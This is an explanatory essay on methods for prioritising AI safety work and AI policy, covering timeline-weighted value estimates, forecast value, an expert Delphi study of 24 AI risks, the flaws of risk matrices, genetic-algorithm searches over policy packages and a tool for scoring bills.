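value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

Here 1 means soon and 2 means later, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how useful today's work would be in it, and r is the total work the problem will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

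| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Usefulness of today's work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work expected, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work on the early scenario is worth about three times as much as a unit on the later one. But this leaves out the people today's work attracts to the field. If work on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done, the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on the later scenario is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The first result ranges from 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates to 153 with everyone's highest, and he acknowledges that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

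He recommends a portfolio of separate efforts for the two scenarios. Under the logarithm, each added unit of work on a problem is worth less than the one before. Suppose the soon problem will receive 10 units of work and the later one 100, ignoring differences in usefulness. The next unit is worth 2.2 times as much on the soon problem as on the later one, so new money should go to the soon problem until it has 22 units. After that, about 18% of each new dollar should go to the soon problem and 82% to the later one.

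The inputs have changed since 2015. The growth model also favours work done soon if the chance of the early scenario is above 25%, counting only these two scenarios. The early window closes in 2035. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that the central estimates for artificial general intelligence from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s, although the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047. Going by the market and model estimates, the chance of the early scenario is probably above 25%.

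Some of the work may also be useful in both scenarios. A commenter on *Broad timelines* expects work for short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and better than the reverse. If more than about a third of the value of that work transfers, work for short timelines is still the better choice in the growth model, even with the 2015 probabilities.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also weighs each scenario by its probability and by how much difference resources make in it, but disputes that short-timeline scenarios offer more leverage. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, argues that people who prioritise them overlook major considerations against doing so, including the expected value of the future. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people specialise according to their position, so that staff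 at AI companies prepare for very short timelines and high-school students for longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

The design of future AI was another uncertainty in the project. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt, warns that years spent making deep neural networks safe could be wasted if advanced AI works differently. As of 2026, the leading systems are still deep neural networks.

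### Which forecasts would change a policy

Predicting when advanced AI will arrive is valuable to a funder only if the date affects how the funder spends. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when to spend on safety. An extension of that model compares two views of when advanced AI will arrive, with medians of 2027 and 2039. The table shows the chance of success, with later successes discounted, if the funder follows the spending schedule suited to each view.

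| Spending schedule | If timelines are short | If timelines are medium | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to short timelines | 21.3% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| Suited to medium timelines | 17.8% | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| The right one in each case | 21.3% | 17.2% | 19.25% |

This has the same structure as the choice between X and Y. Knowing which view is right adds at most 1.75 percentage points, and less if a compromise schedule beats 17.5%. In the extended model, shifting the probability of short timelines by less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing. The inputs are one person's best guesses, but the results suggest that a funder should ignore most updates and pay for evidence that could change its mind completely.

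Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. They think governments should build technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. A better forecast can therefore change the decision on strict requirements but should not affect whether to build expertise. It could still affect how much to spend on expertise, because in some scenarios the money may do more good elsewhere.

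They recommend choosing observable events in advance that would prompt a review of the plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of public models would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in less than six months. A government that reviews its assumptions once a year could easily miss that.

In the economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, learning reduces danger directly. One policy it covers is a one-year pause, in which a company stops improving its models and moves the computing power to safety research. In the main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Pausing at the start lowers this to 15%, and no later pause does better. Waiting helps only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. If productivity triples and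 half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. In these cases, the decision to pause affects the risk far more than the timing does.

Evidence about how productive safety research is would be worth more. The regulator in the model promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. If it can be sure only that research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services when it keeps both promises. If it knows the central estimate is right, that loss can fall to 4.1%. Below 57%, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. The central estimate comes from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

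Many published forecasts are not tied to a choice in this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, give 70%. A reader could take either figure as a reason for stricter laws, more research or better emergency services.

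In an earlier experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, questions developed from interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative about the risk of extinction by 2100 as popular questions on forecasting platforms. The experiment measured this by how far the answers would move the forecasts of eight superforecasters. But even an answer that doubles a funder's estimate of the risk has no value to that funder if they would make the same grants at either estimate.

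Forecasts that mention a policy can mislead too. For FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, an employee asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States did or did not pause the training of advanced models by law before the end of 2026. It answered 62% with a pause and 8% without. The model gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that if one did happen, a disaster had probably prompted it. An analyst who put both numbers into a decision tree would treat the disaster as an effect of the pause and reject the pause for no good reason.

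### What full analysis costs

A full analysis takes time because the number of inputs grows quickly as risks and measures are added. Barrett's structure needs a range for each risk, for each measure's cost, and for each measure's effect on each risk. With 10 risks and 20 measures, that is up to 230 ranges. Like any other way of learning before choosing, the analysis is worth paying for only if it could change which grant the funder makes.

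Many of those ranges would be made up. Barrett gives the food stockpile an effectiveness of 10–90% against every risk, a range so wide that it effectively means nobody knows. He calls his models notional and says they are only meant to illustrate the method. Three of the four inputs in Cotton-Barratt's table are estimates from five people who had not discussed them.

The analysis also compares only the options somebody thought to include. Barrett mentions in a note that producing alternative foods after a disaster might be more cost-effective than stockpiling, but his example leaves this out. Omissions can consistently favour one kind of work. According to the interview with Cotton-Barratt, technical research fits a colleague's funding model better than strategy research because its results are easier to track. Analysts who leave out whatever they cannot quantify will recommend technical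 research partly because of what they left out.

Detail can also create confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. A figure of $2 billion from 10,000 simulations looks more reliable than a committee's score of 3, but the averaging step alone could change the dollar figure more than a hundredfold. Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP had a similar problem. A score of 3 is also easier for anyone to question than a long model, whose algebra few readers will check.

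### Does a score make the same assumptions?

Defenders of full analysis reply that scoring relies on the same assumptions without showing them. They are right about the choice between X and Y, since ranking Y first assumes that the funder has to choose now, and the scores of 6 and 5 don't show that assumption. They are also right about scope. Someone who rates tracking and food only by how well they protect against asteroids has in effect set the value of preventing nuclear famine to zero.

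But a score often requires a weaker assumption than a full analysis. To rank food above tracking, a rater only has to believe that the average risk of nuclear war is above 1.3 in 10,000 a year. Barrett had to specify the whole range of risk, and a poor choice for its upper end could mislead him about the value of research even if the ranking was right. However, the rater would not know that 1.3 in 10,000 was the threshold unless somebody had built the model.

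Stating the assumptions also lets other people update them. Anyone can put a new probability into Cotton-Barratt's formulas and see that the growth model's answer changes at 25%. If the same researchers had only given work done soon a 6 and work done later a 7 in 2015, a reader today could not tell how much of that difference came from timelines that experts have since revised.

The reply fails when the analysis adds assumptions that the score does not require. A rater can prefer tracking to food without deciding how to average a ratio or what the funder would do with $1.8 trillion it did not spend.

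## Ranking policy options on several criteria

A government choosing among AI policies rarely has the probabilities and costs needed for a full decision analysis. It can usually get expert opinion, and a natural first step is to ask the experts which dangers are worst.

### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study led from MIT. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

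For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the harm might be by 2030. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigation | Fall in percentage points |
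|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 7 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between companies or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five still did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

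These figures depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harms such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If the first two thresholds are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000, a thousandth of the value implied by the 2025 survey of research areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot test showed that some existing risks cost more than that each year.

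The raters were also specialists in the risks they rated, and they may worry more about them than other experts do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments are far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one of those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths for a catastrophe.

### Why the worst risk may not deserve the first response

Competitive dynamics is the least likely of the five risks in the table to cause a catastrophe, but mitigation lowers its probability as much as any other risk's. Power centralisation ranks third by probability and last by how much mitigation lowers that probability. A government that tackled the most likely risks first would therefore set different priorities from one that started with the risks mitigation reduces most.

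The falls in probability also don't rank the responses. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting probability has more room to fall, so a large fall doesn't necessarily mean the risk is easy to reduce. They described mitigation only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Nobody estimated what those policies would cost or which would work, whereas the 2025 survey at least asked what $10M of research could achieve.

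To compare measures, a government needs to know how much each would change the risk and how much it would cost. Suppose one measure would cut the chance of an AI-enabled attack by 2 percentage points for $4 billion, and another would cut the chance of a dangerous concentration of power by 1 point for $500 million. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the second measure does four times as much good per dollar, even though it addresses the smaller risk.

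A single measure can also reduce several risks. Preventing the theft of a powerful model, for example, might reduce both cyberattacks and the development of weapons. A list organised by risk splits that benefit among several rows, so the measure may not look like the best response to any of them. The rows can't simply be added up, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks as if they were independent, since the outcomes are probably correlated. Under that assumption, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 would give an 85% chance of at least one.

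A reader of *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), the post announcing the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would change little, AI may be associated with dangers that would exist without it, and policies aimed at AI would remove less risk than the table indicates.

One of the study's researchers is now working on an AI Risk Index. Burnham writes in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the index will compare the practices experts recommend with what companies and governments do. The comparison should reveal neglected measures, but a government would still need to know how much each one reduces risk.

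### How a risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* charts severity against likelihood for all 24 risks, showing how the experts spread their probabilities over the five levels of harm. Many organisations simplify such information further with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one axis and severity categories on the other. Each risk goes into one cell, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority.

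In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a risk matrix, which ranks risks by categories of likelihood and damage, can give a smaller risk the higher priority. Suppose a likelihood above 10% counts as high, and so does damage above $100 billion. A risk that is high on both gets high priority, a risk that is high on one gets medium priority, and the rest get low priority. An 11% chance of $110 billion in damage then gets high priority, while a 9% chance of $1 trillion in damage gets medium priority, even though its expected damage is about seven times as large.

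| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Priority in the matrix | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $90 billion | Low | $8.1 billion |
| B | 12% | $10 billion | Medium | $1.2 billion |

A's expected damage is nearly seven times B's, but the matrix ranks B first because A is just below both cutoffs and B is just above one of them.

The errors are worst when the more likely risks are the less severe ones, which is common. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and the two numbers always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets medium priority, though their product is only 0.035. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets low priority, though their product is 0.14. Every medium-priority risk here has a smaller product than every low-priority one, so ranking them at random would be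 more accurate than using the matrix.

Some points in a higher-priority cell of a risk matrix will be smaller risks than some points in the cell next to it, wherever the lines are drawn. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that this happens because risks with the same product of likelihood and severity lie on a curve, while the cells have straight edges.

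Cox worked out which colourings avoid the worst mistakes. He required every red risk to be larger than every green one, a yellow cell between green and red, and consistent colours for equal risks at the two extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets these conditions: the top corner is red, the lowest row and column are green, and the rest is yellow. Any risk in the lowest third of the likelihood scale is then green, however severe, so the tool is a poor choice for a government worried about unlikely catastrophes.

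In practice, risk matrices may do less damage than the theory suggests. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more frequent infections were generally less severe, as Cox's worst case requires. The matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones, and the researchers found a reversal only after they added invented cases that followed the same trend. But the matrix's lowest category covered a thousandfold range of risk. They concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions, not to drive them.

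*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends two simpler methods when time is short. Analysts can either multiply a few actual numbers without first sorting them into categories, or ask experts for an openly subjective judgement.

The Delphi study avoids part of the problem by keeping the experts' probabilities, but its main ranking is by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. In that ranking, a risk certain to cause level 3 harm ties with one equally likely to cause level 1 or level 5. Level 3 means at most 99 deaths and level 5 means more than a million, so the second risk would cause at least 500,000 deaths on average. The top five risks have averages between 3.44 and 3.49. They include false information, although its chance of catastrophe is only 12.8%.

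### Searching through millions of policy packages

Governments usually adopt several measures together. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* for choosing the whole set at once, because a priority list does not account for correlations between the measures' benefits.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, did this for three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Each policy option assigns an action to somebody, such as "News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories." There were 31 options for political manipulation alone, which can form more than 2 billion packages. The figure of merit for a package is

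F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is public support, and α, β and γ are criterion weights.

| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Stories about each harm, set about five years ahead | A language model (GPT-4), checked by the researchers |
| Policy options | Members of the public, who suggested them after reading the stories |
| Stories rewritten as if the package were in force | A language model |
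| Severity and reach of the harm in each story | A language model (o3-mini), prompted to match ratings by members of the public |
| Cost of each option, from 1 to 3 | The four researchers |
| Public support for each option, up to 21 | Members of the public, who rated agreement and priority |
| Weights | The researchers, who tried several sets |

Political viability enters the ranking through both public support and a veto, not as a separate term. Whenever cost had a weight above zero, the search excluded any option that at least one of the four researchers rated legally or technically unworkable. For political manipulation, this left 22 options, which can be combined into about 4 million packages.

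Rewriting and rating stories for every package would still have taken too much work, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution.

1. The computer generates about 200 random packages, each a string of yes-or-no choices.
2. It scores every package with the formula.
3. It draws pairs of "parent" packages, with better odds for those that scored well.
4. In 80% of pairs, it swaps a section of one parent's choices with the same section of the other's. It then gives each choice a 3% chance of flipping.
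5. It carries the three best packages over unchanged and scores the new generation, until a set number of generations bring no improvement.

This search finds good packages but may miss the best one. Repeated searches with the same weights often ended at different packages with similar scores. Each search took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180.

The next table gives averages over the three harms. The weights are for harm reduction, cost and public support, in that order. The falls are in points on a five-point scale.

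| Weights | Options in the package | Fall in severity | Fall in number of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

The weights matter. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the searches chose at least one option that a researcher had called unworkable. But three well-chosen options reduced severity by 95% as much as 11 options did, so if the estimates of harm are right, a government could ignore most of the list and lose little.

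Equal weights led to very small packages partly because the formula adds up costs but averages public support. For example, disclosure of AI use by news publishers has a cost of 1 and a public rating of 19.74. Adding better digital literacy teaching in schools, which has a cost of 3 and a rating of 18.04, raises the total cost from 1 to 4 and lowers average support to 18.89, although the public strongly favours both.

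The meaning of "equal" also depends on the list of options, because the researchers put the criteria on a common scale based on how much each varied among 1,000 random packages.

Harm reduction is the weakest input, because it depends on whether the language model rewrites a story so that the policy works. The rating model matched people's average ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, but this only shows that it could predict how readers would react to a story. It is not evidence that a real law would have the effect described. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived mitigation, and they recommend the method only for finding policies that deserve further study.

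### Options that no other beats

Suppose a council is considering four packages and can adopt only one. It can eliminate a package without discussing how to weight the criteria if another package is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The packages that remain are called non-dominated.

| Package | Harm removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units | $10M |
| B | 5 units | $6M |
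| C | 4 units | $7M |
| D | 2 units | $1M |

B removes more harm than C and costs less, so the council can drop C. The other three are non-dominated. A costs $9M more than D and removes 8 more units of harm, or about $1.1M per extra unit. Whether that is worthwhile is a value judgement, and showing the council all three packages leaves it to the people responsible for making it. If an analyst applies weights first and reports only the winner, the council may never learn that it had a choice.

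A weighted sum can also hide a useful option. B is the best package for a council that has only $6M to spend, but no set of weights puts it first. A scores highest if a unit of harm removed is worth more than about $1.1M, and D does if it is worth less.

Barnett and colleagues considered searching for the whole non-dominated set, known as the Pareto frontier, but decided to fix the weights first. They argue that this forces people to state their priorities openly instead of picking a favourite afterwards. The concern is reasonable, because an official shown three packages could choose one to please a donor and justify it with whichever criterion it does best on. A council could address this by publishing the non-dominated packages and explaining in writing why the extra harm removed was or was not worth the extra cost.

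Keeping only the non-dominated options becomes less helpful as criteria are added. If 100 options have unrelated scores on each criterion, about 5 are non-dominated on two criteria, 14 on three and 44 on five. Somebody then has to narrow the list by other means, such as a minimum standard on each criterion or a range of acceptable weights.

### A tool for scoring the text of a law

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that instead scores the text of a bill. It gives separate scores for national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy, and does not combine them into a total.

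Each attribute has a rubric with its own weights. For safety and security, they are:

- testing and evaluation, 25%;
- incident reporting, cybersecurity, and human oversight, 15% each;
- protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, and protection from physical or personal harm, 10% each.

The software splits the bill into overlapping passages of 200 words. It converts each passage and each rubric item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each passage is to each item. The bill's score for an item comes from the most similar passage.

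A high score means that a bill discusses a subject, not that the bill would do any good. The method cannot distinguish a provision that requires something from one that forbids it or grants an exemption. A bill that abolished safety testing could therefore score about as well on that item as a bill that introduced it. Carvão and colleagues state this limitation, but a busy legislator could still mistake the scores for a ranking of merit.

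The attributes are also hard to separate. The 20 model policies chosen to represent safety and security averaged 53.3 on that attribute and 54.7 on national security. The researchers regard such overlap as a finding, because cybersecurity laws serve both aims. They also note that this kind of software tends to compress scores into a narrow range, which would also make scores on different attributes similar.

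Commercial language models separated the attributes much more sharply than the tool did. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the tool gave 50.3 for antitrust and 39.2 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5. Carvão and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the commercial models miss secondary themes. The comparison doesn't show which scores are more accurate, because it included no human scores.

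Before finishing the tool, the researchers interviewed 24 experts and surveyed 16 people, some of whom they had also interviewed. One anonymous respondent, who claimed expertise in national security, urged them to remove the national security score. The respondent cited "unacceptable error rates in high-stakes domains" and the secrecy of the field, where officials often cannot explain how a policy works. The researchers kept the score and stressed that the tool should assist human judgement.

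The respondent had a good point, because much of what determines a law's effect on national security may be classified, and software that reads only the published text will miss it. Reweighting the rubric would not fix this. But a user who compared bills on only the other four scores would be giving national security no weight. It would probably be better to replace the number with a written assessment by people who have access to the relevant information.

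### Who should set the weights

Specialists should estimate what each option would do, as they did in Denver's dispute over police bullets. When a public body is choosing, the public or people who answer to it should decide how much money or liberty a reduction in harm is worth.

The policy simulation shows how easily the two kinds of judgement mix. Members of the public rated legal action against news organisations that spread fake news at 13.92 out of 21, but the researchers ruled it out because it would infringe freedom of speech. Many people would agree, but the researchers were weighing two conflicting public values, not estimating a cost, and one researcher's objection was enough to exclude an option. A government could reasonably treat basic rights as a limit that no score can override, provided that a legislature or court defines the limit.

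Public ratings also mix judgements. People often support a policy because they expect it to work, and the simulation already counts that under harm reduction. In a better survey, people would see the estimated effects and costs before choosing the package they prefer.

It would also avoid asking for percentages. Even the experts who reviewed the scoring tool found its weights too abstract to criticise numerically, but they readily discussed the items in the rubrics. A citizens' panel would find it easier to debate whether to spend another $9M to remove 8 more units of harm.

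Barnett and colleagues suggest a sequence in which experts remove unworkable options, the algorithm searches for the greatest reduction in harm, experts estimate the costs, and the public then votes on the options. The public gets a concrete choice, but only among the options left after the earlier steps. A low-cost, popular measure with a modest effect might never reach the vote. Starting from the non-dominated packages would keep such a measure on the list.

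The results also depend on whose ratings are used. The simulation's public ratings came from online participants who did not represent any particular electorate, and Barnett and colleagues say a real exercise would need a representative sample of those affected. Even with such a sample, an average can hide a serious loss to a minority. Barnett and colleagues suggest that later versions could guarantee protected groups a minimum benefit, which would again be a limit rather than a weight.

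Anyone can download the scoring tool's code and substitute their own weights. This lets readers check whether a conclusion depends on the researchers' priorities, but it also lets an official try different weights until a favoured bill scores highest. A public body that uses weights should therefore publish them before it sees the scores, then also publish the results under a few alternative weightings that its critics propose.

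Public involvement on this scale may be unlikely. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked 29 European experts to rate possible AI policies by how desirable and how probable they were. The experts considered greater citizen participation desirable but less probable than other policy directions. A campaign group has good reason to rank a proposal lower if it is unlikely to be adopted, because that reduces the expected benefit of campaigning. The institution that would adopt the proposal should not count the low probability against it, because that probability is largely a prediction of the institution's own decision.
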